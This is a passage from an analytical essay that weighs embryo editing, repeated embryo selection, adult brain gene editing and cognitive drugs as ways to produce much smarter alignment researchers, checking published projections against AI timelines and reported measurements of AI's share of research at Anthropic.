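The starting IQ makes little difference to the projected gain, since even very intelligent people carry thousands of variants that lower IQ. Using only variants that at least one parent carries doesn't reduce the gain much. Larger genetic studies would increase it by finding more variants and showing more clearly which ones are causal. Denecke and Korpan expect that, with data from a million people, 300 edits could give someone a stronger genetic predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived.

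Some diseases would take far fewer edits. Denecke and Korpan estimate that fewer than a dozen edits could virtually eliminate diabetes, Alzheimer's disease or multiple sclerosis, because a few common variants have large effects on the risk. Intelligence doesn't seem to have variants like that. In *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025), Benson-Tilsen expects nearly all variants to change IQ by less than half a point.

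### Why the plan needs edited stem cells

Denecke and Korpan thought in 2025 that perhaps five edits were feasible in an embryo. Each edit would add less than half an IQ point, so five would add less than 2.5 points.

The simplest method is to inject gene editors into a newly fertilized egg, as the scientist He Jiankui did to produce the first gene-edited children. This leaves about a day to work, because edits made after the cell divides reach only some of the child's cells. Injecting too many editors at once will kill the cell, and nobody can fix a mistake afterward.

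Stem cells would remove the time limit. Researchers could make a few edits, let the cells multiply, read their DNA, discard any damaged ones and edit the rest again. According to Denecke and Korpan, the most edits anyone had accumulated in stem cells by early 2025 was about ten.

An edited stem cell would still have to become a baby, but stem cells lose the ability to form a whole organism once researchers grow them in a dish. In December 2023, the biologist Sergiy Velychko and his collaborators reported that a modified protein, super-SOX, could return cells to a state much like that of a very early embryo. In mice, embryos made from one line of these cells produced live births 90% of the time. For a human baby, a donor embryo would have to supply the placenta, and Denecke and Korpan want the technique to produce healthy monkeys before human trials begin.

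Benson-Tilsen considers this step the main bottleneck, ahead of editing and polygenic scores. DNA carries chemical marks that help determine which genes are active, and a fetus needs the patterns that eggs and sperm provide. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep put DNA from ordinary body cells into eggs without first correcting the marks. Their 277 attempts produced 29 embryos that they could transfer and only one lamb.

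Several companies are trying to make eggs from stem cells, which would be another way to turn an edited cell into a child. But only half of the child's DNA would come from the edited egg, so the gain would be about 25 points instead of 50.

If editing worked, losing an embryo would matter less than it does with selection. Branwen's *Embryo Editing* points out that a couple who lose their highest-scoring embryo under selection have to settle for a lower-scoring one, whereas edited embryos would all have about the same gain.

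### Which variants cause the difference

The discount for neighbouring variants doesn't remove associations that come from family or regional circumstances, and editing variants that have only such associations would do nothing. Denecke and Korpan first assumed that these associations were negligible, then revised their model to treat only about 82% of the effect as direct (caused by the child's own genes).

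The sibling studies give conflicting evidence on whether that is low enough. Herasight's score kept 88% of its strength within families in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), while the score that Lin and colleagues tested kept only about half. A statistician who criticized the projection guessed that only a third of the associations are causal.

Ranking the variants creates another bias. Variants rank highly partly because they have large effects and partly because chance exaggerated their effects in the study. Suppose the true effects have an SD of 0.1 IQ points and the errors in estimating them have the same SD. A variant with an estimated effect of 0.4 points would have a true effect of about 0.2, on average. Denecke and Korpan's method already shrinks its estimates for this reason. The statistician thought it should shrink them more, but conceded that he or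 she had misunderstood part of the method. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how many variants affect intelligence and how large their effects are, which nobody knows precisely.

The adjustment for test reliability was simply wrong, as Denecke and Korpan agreed when a reader pointed it out. To convert effects from UK Biobank's test, with a reliability of about 0.61, to a good IQ test with one of about 0.9, they should have multiplied by √(0.9/0.61), or 1.21. They left out the square root and multiplied by 1.48. Correcting this and then applying different estimates of the direct share gives:

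| Assumption | IQ points from 500 edits |
|---|---|
| As first published | 50 |
| Reliability corrected | 41 |
| Reliability corrected, 82% of the effect direct | 34 |
| Reliability corrected, half of the effect direct | 21 |
| Reliability corrected, a third of the effect direct | 14 |

Denecke and Korpan revised their own estimate up, to about 85 points. They had learned that Herasight, an embryo-selection company, had a much better polygenic score than the public one they were using, so they assumed that their model could explain more of the variation in intelligence. Going from 34 points to 85 requires the better score to make the edits two and a half times as effective. That is a large improvement to assume, because Herasight's score predicts differences between British siblings only about 1.3 times as well as the score built mostly from published results. Better data could help editing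 by more than that if it identified the causal variants, but Herasight's score wasn't public, and Denecke and Korpan hadn't yet released their code when they announced the new figure. If half of the effect is direct instead of 82%, the gain falls from 85 points to 52.

### Whether hundreds of small effects add up

All of these figures assume that each edit adds the same amount however many others the embryo has. Studies of living people support this assumption within the ordinary range, but they can't test it far outside that range. For someone starting at an IQ of 100, five favourable variants would give 105 if each added 1 point and 105.1 if each multiplied IQ by 1.01, a difference no study could detect. With 500 variants, the predictions are 600 and about 14,500. Neither is believable, and the true relationship could just as easily flatten out or turn downwards.

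Even a 50-point gain would require extrapolating far beyond the polygenic scores found in people. About one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or higher, through a mixture of known variants, unknown variants, upbringing and luck. Editing would have to produce the whole gain with the known variants. One SD on Herasight's polygenic score corresponds to 6.7 IQ points, so a gain of 50 points would mean raising the score by more than 7 SD. In a sample of half a million people, we would expect only about 16 to score at least 4 SD above average.

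Denecke and Korpan reply with examples from other traits and species. Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player, is about 7 SD taller than average, which a study of his DNA partly attributed to an unusually large number of ordinary height variants. Breeders have made chickens about 40 SD heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing variants.

These examples show that the effects of variants can keep adding up well beyond the normal range, at least for body size. Intelligence may be different, because many features of the brain probably work best at an intermediate level. If a hundred variants each raise a chemical signal that most people have too little of, the first few edits will help, but the next fifty may do serious harm. But many of the variants that lower IQ may be slightly damaging mutations that make neurons less efficient, and gene editing could repair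 any number of those without overshooting. Nobody knows what share of the variants is of each kind.

Chicken breeders also had many generations in which to notice problems, while parents of an edited child would be making the whole change in one generation. Denecke and Korpan accept this and don't want to push the first enhanced generation much beyond the natural human range. In an earlier post, they calculated that a genome with every favourable variant would have a predicted IQ of about 900, but compared taking that figure literally to trying to reach the Moon by climbing a very tall ladder.

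Another reason for doubt is that natural selection should already have spread any simple genetic change that makes people more intelligent without a downside. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls this Algernon's law and lists ways around it. Harmful mutations arise faster than natural selection can remove them all, so stronger selection could remove more. A brain that needs more energy would have been a serious disadvantage when food was scarce, but the extra energy hardly matters now. These arguments make large gains plausible, but they don't show that any particular set of 500 edits would be harmless.

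*Methods for strong human germline engineering* notes that editing also creates combinations of neighbouring variants that may never have existed in a living person. If a variant is harmless only alongside its usual neighbours, changing a neighbour could cause damage that studies of unedited people would not have revealed. Selection avoids most of this risk because it passes on whole segments that have already worked in someone.

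### Checking the result

Ordinary IQ tests couldn't confirm the larger projections. Denecke and Korpan's revised gain of 85 points would take an average embryo to 185, a level expected in only about 60 people worldwide. They think norming tests on more people might raise the upper limit of the usable range to somewhere between 150 and 170.

Abilities measured in natural units could help test for large gains. A commenter on *Superbabies* (2024), an overview of the biology behind these proposals, suggests reaction time, the number of digits someone can repeat backwards, and vocabulary size. Researchers know how strongly each is related to general intelligence, so they could predict the results for someone 5 or 6 SD above average and check whether an enhanced person matched them. A match would be good evidence of a large gain, although the predictions assume that these relationships hold outside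 the normal range.

The children would have to grow up before they could contribute to alignment research. Denecke and Korpan themselves think it more likely than not that AI will have taken over the world before the first generation reaches adulthood.

### Repeated selection

Shulman and Bostrom, who made some of the earliest projections for a single round of embryo selection, also proposed repeating it. A laboratory would choose the embryos with the highest polygenic scores, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. This would allow selective breeding over several generations without waiting for each one to grow up.

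Repeated selection avoids the diminishing returns that limit a single round. Choosing the best of ten embryos gains 7.3 IQ points if the within-family correlation is 0.448, so five rounds would gain up to about 37. If each round gains 11.5 points, as Shulman and Bostrom assume, the total would be about 58. Both totals are slightly too high because each round reduces the variation left for the next.

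Five rounds would have to start with 16 couples to avoid crossing close relatives. Their best embryos would be paired in eight crosses, then four, two and one. At ten embryos per couple or cross, that makes 310 embryos, fewer than the 500 that Denecke and Korpan's single round needs for 12 points. But the final child would have 32 genetic founders and would get only about 3% of its DNA from each, which few couples would want. Starting with fewer people would leave less variation to select from and raise the risk of inherited disease.

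Metacelsus (2022), in *Meiosis is all you need*, proposed a faster method that selects among cells instead of embryos. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles a cell's two sets of chromosomes and leaves each daughter cell with one set. A laboratory could put ordinary cells through meiosis, keep the daughter cells with the best polygenic scores, fuse them in pairs and repeat. *Superbabies* says meiosis takes only a few hours, while eggs take about six months to mature in the body.

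The hard part has been getting cells to complete meiosis in a dish. In 2024, Metacelsus reported getting them about three-quarters of the way through. The Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish* describes a study that started meiosis in human cells more directly than earlier methods did. The study's first author, Merrick Pierson Smela, said that making eggs and sperm would require getting cells to complete the meiotic divisions. The final cell would also need the right chemical marks on its DNA, as an edited stem cell would.

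### What 10 SD of selection would give

Benson-Tilsen estimates that repeated meiosis could raise a polygenic score by more than 10 SD, once laboratories can induce it in cells that keep growing. The very rough estimates of cost and time are $100,000 and a few months. Fewer than one person in 10²² would have a score that high by chance. But the genetic change would be modest. Suppose a score counts 10,000 variants with equal effects, and each copy of a chromosome has a 50% chance of carrying the favourable version of a given variant. The average person then has the favourable version in 10,000 of 20,000 places, and the SD is about 71. Raising the score by 10 SD would increase the number to about 10,700, or 53.5% instead of 50%.

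The gain in IQ depends on how well the score predicts intelligence:

Gain in IQ points = 15 × r × SDs of selection

Benson-Tilsen uses a score that explains just over 12% of the variation in IQ and rounds this down to one-ninth, which makes the correlation one-third. At that correlation, 10 SD of selection gives 3.3 SD of intelligence, or 50 points. The 12% comes from comparing people in general, so the table adds three estimates that use within-family correlations, corrected for test reliability.

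| Source of r | r | IQ points from 10 SD of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen's original calculation | 0.33 | 50 |
| Herasight's score | 0.448 | 67 |
| Score built mostly from published results, UK Biobank | 0.35 | 53 |
| Lin and colleagues, age 25 | 0.19 | 29 |

Benson-Tilsen's projection of 50 points therefore holds up reasonably well. With Herasight's correlation, the projection rises to 67 points, and the correlation's 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.50 gives a range of 60 to 75. That interval covers only sampling error in the sibling studies. A larger uncertainty is that the relationship between the score and intelligence may weaken several SD beyond anyone in those studies. With the correlation Lin and colleagues found, the gain would be less than half as large.

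Parents could also divide the selection among several traits while giving up fairly little of the IQ gain. If the traits are unrelated, the squares of the SDs add up, so 10 SD of selection could become 8 SD on the IQ score and 6 SD on a health score (64 + 36 = 100). With Herasight's correlation, the IQ gain would fall only from 67 points to 54. The trade-off is steeper with editing, because each edit used for health is generally one fewer for intelligence.

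*Methods for strong human germline engineering* concludes that selection is more powerful than editing when both are weak, because selection uses every variant in the score, while a few dozen edits change only the best ones. Editing is more powerful when laboratories can make many hundreds of edits, because it can add variants that neither parent has. For either method, Benson-Tilsen expects the highest safe IQ to become the limit if the technology works well enough.

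### Editing adult brains

Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Before their work on embryos, Denecke and Korpan proposed a way to do this in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023). They suggested injecting tiny fat bubbles, like those in some COVID vaccines, into the bloodstream. The bubbles would deliver instructions for making gene editors to the brain's roughly 200 billion cells.

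The proposal calculates that edits worth about 30 IQ points in an embryo would be worth much less in an adult. It assumes that the average brain cell would receive only half of the edits, and that each edit would have half its usual effect because part of its work happens during development. Three smaller discounts allow for variants that editors can't reach (10%), variants that are too risky to change (2%) and harm from accidental edits (5%). Together:

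0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.21

About 79% of the benefit disappears, so the 30-point gain shrinks to about 6. The proposal projects a gain of over 100 points for adults, but that requires 2,500 edits and genetic data from 3 million people with IQ scores. At the time, such data existed for about 135,000 people.

The discount for development, which assumes that adults keep half of the effect, is little more than a guess. Some genes are active mainly before birth. The activity of one gene involved in the growth of new neurons falls about 80-fold between the second trimester and age 27, so editing it in an adult would probably do little. Other genes, including groups that help maintain connections between neurons, stay active throughout life. One sceptical reader thought adults might keep only 1% to 20% of the effect, which would reduce the projected gain from 6 points to between 0.1 and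 2.5.

Delivery is at least as difficult. The liver traps most fat bubbles that enter the bloodstream, and the rest have to cross the blood-brain barrier. They would then need to deliver hundreds of different edits to each cell. The proposal cites an experiment that made 31 edits at once, but in a type of laboratory cell that is unusually easy to edit. A commenter on the 2023 proposal thought choosing and making the edits would be easy compared with delivering them, and expected a proof of concept in mice alone to take 10 to 20 years and at least $5 million to $10 million.

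Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for adult editing is 2 to 3 SD, or 30 to 45 IQ points. With the proposal's 79% discount for editing adults instead of embryos, gaining even 30 points would take edits that would add about 140 points in an embryo.

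## Measured gains against what the plans need

The methods researchers have tested add a few IQ points at best, while the enhancement-first plan calls for people smarter than anyone alive. A few points could still help if researchers can solve alignment by accumulating ordinary work, but they would help much less if the solution depends on an insight far out of everyone's reach.

### Where the targets come from

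Benson-Tilsen aims for many people with an IQ of 205, which is 7 SD above average. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* briefly argues that if the present population can't do the necessary philosophy in time, the people who do it will have to be smarter than anyone alive. The world has a handful of people at +6 SD and probably nobody at +7, so +7 is the lowest whole number that is high enough. Benson-Tilsen doesn't aim higher because larger changes to the process that creates humans would add unnecessary risk.

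This is a better argument for "smarter than anyone alive" than for an IQ of 205 in particular. It includes no estimate of how hard alignment is, so people at +7 SD might fail too. People at +6 SD might succeed if thousands of them worked on the problem, but the curve predicts only about eight in the world. Benson-Tilsen also uses a lower bar in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which describes strong amplification as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points. That would take an average person to 150 at most.

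Yudkowsky and Soares ask for people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein but don't say how large a step is. Einstein never took a modern IQ test, so any conversion to points would be a guess. Reaching that level would be an enormous change for an ordinary researcher. The enhancement page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website calls these improvements modest, which is true only relative to Einstein.

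The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says it is very uncertain whether an enhancement plan would work in practice. It expresses more confidence that enhancement deserves far more investment than it gets, as one of several strategies to pursue after AI companies shut down.

### The gap in IQ points

Suppose a typical alignment researcher is 2.5 to 3 SD above average, with an IQ of about 138 to 145. Reaching +7 SD would take another 60 to 68 points. The table compares each method's gain with the 60-point figure. It also uses Benson-Tilsen's categories, which in IQ points are weak (under 15), medium (15 to 37.5) and strong (over 37.5). Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the cut-offs are arbitrary.

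| Method | Gain in IQ points | Share of a 60-point gap | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep, for someone already rested | about 0 | 0% | weak |
| Working memory training | 0.1 | under 1% | weak |
| Another year of education | 0.2 to 0.4 | under 1% | weak |
| Brain stimulation | 0.2 to 0.9 | up to 2% | weak |
| Creatine | about 1 | 2% | weak |
| Modafinil | 2.0 to 2.4 | 3% to 4% | weak |
| Methylphenidate | 4.2 | 7% | weak |
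| Editing adult brains (projected) | 6 | 10% | weak |
| Best of 10 embryos (projected) | 7.3 | 12% | weak |
| Best of 100 embryos (projected) | 11.9 | 20% | weak |
| 500 edits to an embryo (projected) | 14 to 85 | 23% to 142% | weak to strong |
| Repeated selection, 10 SD (projected) | 29 to 67 | 48% to 112% | medium to strong |

The drug figures are generous because they assume that every part of an IQ test improves and that able researchers gain as much as the average volunteer. Even so, no tested method closes even a tenth of the gap. Only embryo editing and repeated selection might close it.

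The embryo methods would raise a child's IQ above what it would otherwise have been, so they also can't take an existing researcher from 145 to 205. Suppose both parents have an IQ of 155. According to the *Overview*, genes account for more than 70% of differences in IQ. If the share is 70% and genetic effects simply add up, the couple's children would average just under 139, because the rest of the parents' advantage isn't genetic. A 50-point gain would bring a child from that average to about 189. To reach 205, the parents would have to average about 179, which the curve predicts for only about 600 people in the world.

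### If progress adds up across people

Under the hiring formula, three extra IQ points correspond to about 3% more output. If a field's progress is the sum of its members' output, multiplying that percentage by the size of the field gives the equivalent number of extra researchers.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. Its author made an intuitive guess of each organization's headcount from its staff page and publications. Readers thought the totals were too low. One noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising and suggested that the current count might miss a third to a half of the people. The number of technical researchers in 2025 may therefore have been 900 to 1,200.

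With 1,000 researchers, a 3% gain adds as much work as hiring 30 more. If the drug works for only half of each day, the gain falls to the equivalent of about 14 hires. If a few researchers produce most of the field's output, the same 3 points might raise output by 6% to 9%, equivalent to hiring 60 to 90 researchers.

Thirty researchers is a useful number in such a small field, but a small part of its normal growth. The number of technical researchers was growing by about 21% a year, or 3% roughly every eight weeks, so a drug that permanently raised everyone's output by 3% would put the field about eight weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

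Expressing the gain as a number of new recruits may slightly understate it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that alignment is hard to divide among many people, because each researcher has to understand most of the known obstacles before choosing a direction. Newcomers therefore duplicate a lot of work. Making each existing researcher 3% faster avoids that problem and the need to train 30 extra people.

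The best-known argument for small gains applies the same multiplication to all of science. In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, Bostrom (2008) imagined a safe, cheap drug that improves all-round cognitive performance by 1%. Nobody taking it would notice much, but if the world's 10 million scientists all benefited, science would speed up about as much as it would from adding 100,000 scientists. Bostrom argued that even Einstein or Darwin couldn't have contributed that much.

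The argument treats 1% better thinking as 1% more science. By the hiring formula, 1% more output corresponds to about 1 IQ point. An ordinary trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small, even with a full IQ test. Most of the trials behind the drug estimates had a few dozen people, so researchers could have tested a drug as valuable as Bostrom's in several of them without detecting the gain.

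Most of the benefit would also go to other fields, including work on more powerful AI. For 1,000 alignment researchers, a 1% gain equals 10 extra people, out of Bostrom's 100,000 new scientists.

### If the problem needs a rare insight

Adding up output makes more sense for running experiments or testing AI models than for a problem that nobody below a certain level of ability can solve. If only someone at +7 SD can solve alignment, a thousand researchers with an IQ of 145 won't solve it by each producing 3% more papers.

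How much a small gain helps depends on how far away the threshold is. Suppose the 1,000 researchers' IQs are normally distributed with a mean of 141 and an SD of 10. If the threshold is 205, the chance that any of them reaches it is about 1 in 13 million. Adding 3 points to everyone's IQ raises that chance nearly sevenfold, but only to about 1 in 2 million.

With a threshold of 175, the same 3 points raise the expected number of researchers above it from about 0.3 to 1. So even if there is a threshold, weak methods are valuable when the best researchers are already close to it, though nearly useless when it is far above the whole field.

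The main evidence for a distant threshold is that nobody has solved alignment yet. We'd expect the same if the problem were merely difficult, since about a thousand people have worked on it, most of them for only a few years. Einstein's example suggests that some insights depend on exceptional individuals, but it doesn't show that alignment needs an insight beyond his ability, or that nobody else would have found general relativity.

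One reader of Benson-Tilsen's proposal guessed that editing adult brains might add only 0.2 or 0.3 SD for someone already at +6 SD, but that going from +6 to +6.3 might matter almost as much as going from average to +3. The reader argued that someone that capable could work out better ways of thinking and use those to find still better ones. If so, each IQ point would be worth about ten times as much at +6 SD as between average and +3 SD.

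Benson-Tilsen agreed that something like this happens but doubted the effect was so strong. The reader conceded that the evidence was a few impressive individuals. In the Finnish data on inventors, a point was worth only about one and a half times as much near the top as in the middle, though that study had almost nobody above 145. A gain of 0.2 SD for the best researchers would be well worth having at either rate, but it would substitute for a much larger gain only if the reader's estimate were right.

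### Small gains across a whole population

Benson-Tilsen's two cases, a weak method used by 10% of people and a strong one used by 1%, both rest on this relationship:

Overall increase = (1 − p) + p × m

Here p is the share of people who use the method, and m is the factor by which it multiplies the share of users with IQs of 160 or more. One person in 31,600 has an IQ that high. A user who gains 0.5 SD can reach 160 from 152.5, and one person in 4,300 has an IQ of at least 152.5, so m is 7.3. If 10% of people use the method, the number of people in the world with IQs of 160 or more would grow by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.3, or about 1.6, from about 250,000 to about 410,000.

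A user who gains 3 SD can reach 160 from a starting IQ of 115. One person in 6.3 starts at 115 or above, so m is about 5,000. If only 1% of people use the method, the number of people at 160 or above will rise about 50-fold, to nearly 13 million. The strong method would need only about a million users to match the 1.6-fold increase that the weak method produces with 800 million.

Embryo selection is far from either case. If 2.5% of babies came from IVF and each gained 3 IQ points, that generation would have only about 3% more people with IQs of 160 or above.

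These multipliers don't apply to an existing team. In the invented group of 1,000 researchers, about 29 have an IQ of 160 or more. Adding 0.5 SD to everyone would raise that number to about 125, but the group wouldn't do four times as much excellent work, because each of the 96 people who newly reached 160 would have gained only 7.5 points. By the hiring formula, the team's output would rise by about 7%.

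Enhancing a population would produce more people with IQs of 160 or above, and the benefit depends on how many of them choose to work on alignment. If 29 of the world's 250,000 people in that range work on alignment now and the proportion stays the same, the weak method would add about 18 such researchers and the strong one about 1,450, enough to transform the field. The weak method would require enhancing 800 million people to add those 18, and it would surely be easier to persuade 18 people who already have IQs that high.

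A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI, even though the subject is now in the news. The commenter concludes that good judgment about which problems matter has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. That conclusion is too strong, because people may have other commitments or disagree about the danger. But the observation suggests that a shortage of very intelligent people isn't the only thing limiting the field.

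### Whether weak methods add up

Several weak methods could together make a stronger one if their effects added up. The gains above from training, education, stimulation, creatine, modafinil and methylphenidate would then total about 9 points at most, or 0.6 SD. That is still weak amplification and covers only 15% of the 60-point gap. Reaching Benson-Tilsen's cut-off for a strong method would take about 16 separate gains the size of modafinil's.

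Benson-Tilsen doubts that even the existing gains would add up. Many of the methods are stimulants, and beyond a certain point taking more of them makes people think worse. Others repair a deficit and do little for someone who is already thinking well. Methods that work in different ways might combine better, as caffeine and a good night's sleep seem to, but somebody has to develop each one separately.

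Benson-Tilsen says that any of these general arguments could easily be wrong. General intelligence may depend on many features of the brain that each need a slight adjustment. In that case, each method would have a tiny effect alone, but a set of methods acting on different features could produce a medium or even strong gain. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some useful weak methods remain undiscovered, and would like to see a determined, well-documented search for them.

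A trial of the whole combination would be cheaper than separate trials of its parts. If the combination raised full IQ by 9 points, a trial with about 45 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. A null result would count against a large combined gain without separate tests of each ingredient. The trial would need several reasoning tests that participants hadn't practised, and doctors would have to check that the drugs were safe together, since combining two stimulants may not be.

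Weak methods could also have indirect benefits. A method that clearly worked might attract money and talent to stronger ones, and researchers working on enhancement could use it themselves. Benson-Tilsen accepts both points but still thinks a small field should put most of its effort into strong methods.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

A researcher can take a drug now, but a child selected as an embryo today won't do research for 20 to 25 years. If 1,000 researchers each produce 3% more from now on, they will do 750 extra researcher-years of work before that child turns 25.

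Strong methods would take longer still, because nobody has finished developing them. A reply under *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimates that strong genetic methods might be technically ready in 5 to 10 years with something like $200 million to $1 billion. *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* describes a 2026 funding round for human enhancement with a planned total of $2 million to $4 million. Even with $200 million to $1 billion, the first strongly enhanced researchers would start work in about 25 to 35 years.

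Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) on whether AI is coming too soon for genetic methods concedes that they will be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. Here AGI means AI that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after somebody built it. But the *FAQ* argues that even a small chance of a long wait makes the work worthwhile. If enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years, and faster research brings that forward to 40, the benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those two dates:

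Benefit = (1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

Here h is the chance that AGI arrives in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The *FAQ* works through values of 5% and 10%. The table also includes 20% and shows the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after 30 years, when the first strongly enhanced researchers might be starting work.

| Chance of AGI each year | Typical (median) wait | No AGI after 30 years | Reduction in risk from succeeding 10 years sooner |
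|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 21% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 7 years | 4% | 1.0 percentage point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points |

Reducing the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point would justify a great deal of spending. But the formula assumes that the enhanced people succeed. If their chance of success is one in five, the benefit at a 10% yearly risk falls to 0.2 percentage points. It almost disappears for someone who expects AGI within a few years.

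A long halt to AI development would change this completely. The *FAQ* points out that, if enhancement is humanity's only way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat a halt as a requirement. Another page of their supplement, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, answers with a flat no and compares the attempt to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T.

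Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but strong methods for adults may not arrive any sooner. The *FAQ* argues that nobody knows how to make an adult brain much smarter, so researchers would have to try many approaches one after another. Each experiment could take months or years, and animals can't replace human subjects because no animal test of intelligence carries over well to humans. Benson-Tilsen expects the search to take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

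### How much research AI already does

The *FAQ* also disputes that AGI is likely to come soon. It argues that AI systems get most of their abilities by copying human writing, need far more examples than people do, and are worse at inventing good new concepts. AI speeds up the coding in AI research, but coding isn't what holds back the most important ideas. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks it's a mistake to be more than 80% sure of AGI within 15 years.

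A commenter replied that AI systems no longer learn only by copying. Developers also train them by trial and error on tasks the developers may not know how to solve, which can produce skills that no human demonstrated. The commenter still thought progress might be slow for years, because a system that has to build a new model to learn each new skill can improve only as fast as it can build models.

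Evidence from 2026 also suggests that AI helps with more than coding. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the AI company Anthropic, proposes ways to measure AI's share of AI research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while a human supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

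To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. Anthropic's own model may misjudge AI's contribution, but a consistent bias wouldn't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

Choosing what to do next is closer to the judgment that Benson-Tilsen thinks AI lacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude did as well or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a Claude model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what an outside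 evaluator could measure. These results don't prove that AI will soon produce the ideas needed for AGI, but they make a plan that needs 25 to 35 more years look riskier than it did in 2025.

A 3% gain is also small compared with what researchers report getting from AI. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, according to gentic.news, and their median estimate was that the company's newest model let them produce about four times as much. That is a 300% increase, a hundred times the 3% gain from 3 IQ points. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them, but even a tenth of that increase, 30%, would be ten times the drug's effect.

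The comparison is less relevant if AI can't do the hardest parts of alignment research, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. AI would then mostly shorten the time available for that research. Better human judgment could also become more valuable as AI takes over routine work. The Decoder reports that code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because people can't check code as fast as AI writes it. A researcher who supervises many AI systems applies any improvement in judgment to all their work, so a 3% gain would be 3% of a much larger output.

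### Enhanced people would speed up AI too

Many more people work on making AI powerful than on making it safe, and a drug or genetic method open to everyone would help both groups. Suppose AI companies need 10 more years to build superintelligence, and alignment researchers need 15 to learn how to make it safe. If everyone works 3% faster, those times fall to 9.7 and 14.6 years. If everyone works twice as fast, they fall to 5 and 7.5. In both cases, superintelligence arrives sooner and alignment still finishes too late. For alignment to finish first, its speedup factor would have to be more than 1.5 times that of AI development.

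*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons why AI development might gain more than alignment from cognitive enhancement. AI development has plenty of experiments that many people can run at once, and ideas that work can quickly lead to others. Alignment has fewer useful experiments and depends more on patience, humility and wisdom, which IQ measures poorly. AI companies also pay very well. On this view, alignment benefits mainly from extremely smart people, while AI development also benefits from people who are only somewhat smarter. A cheap, weak, widely available enhancement would therefore be the worst kind for alignment.

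A few things favour alignment. Training very large AI models depends heavily on money and computer chips, which extra intelligence does little to supply. Alignment researchers could also take a drug that others don't bother with, although people at AI companies can get the same prescriptions. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* suggests that a credible way to make people smarter might weaken the case for building AGI, though probably not by much.

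A halt would stop large training runs, which governments can detect by their chips and electricity use. It would be much less effective against exploratory research on new kinds of AI, which people can do on ordinary computers. Enhanced people might therefore keep speeding up that research even after the AI companies had closed.
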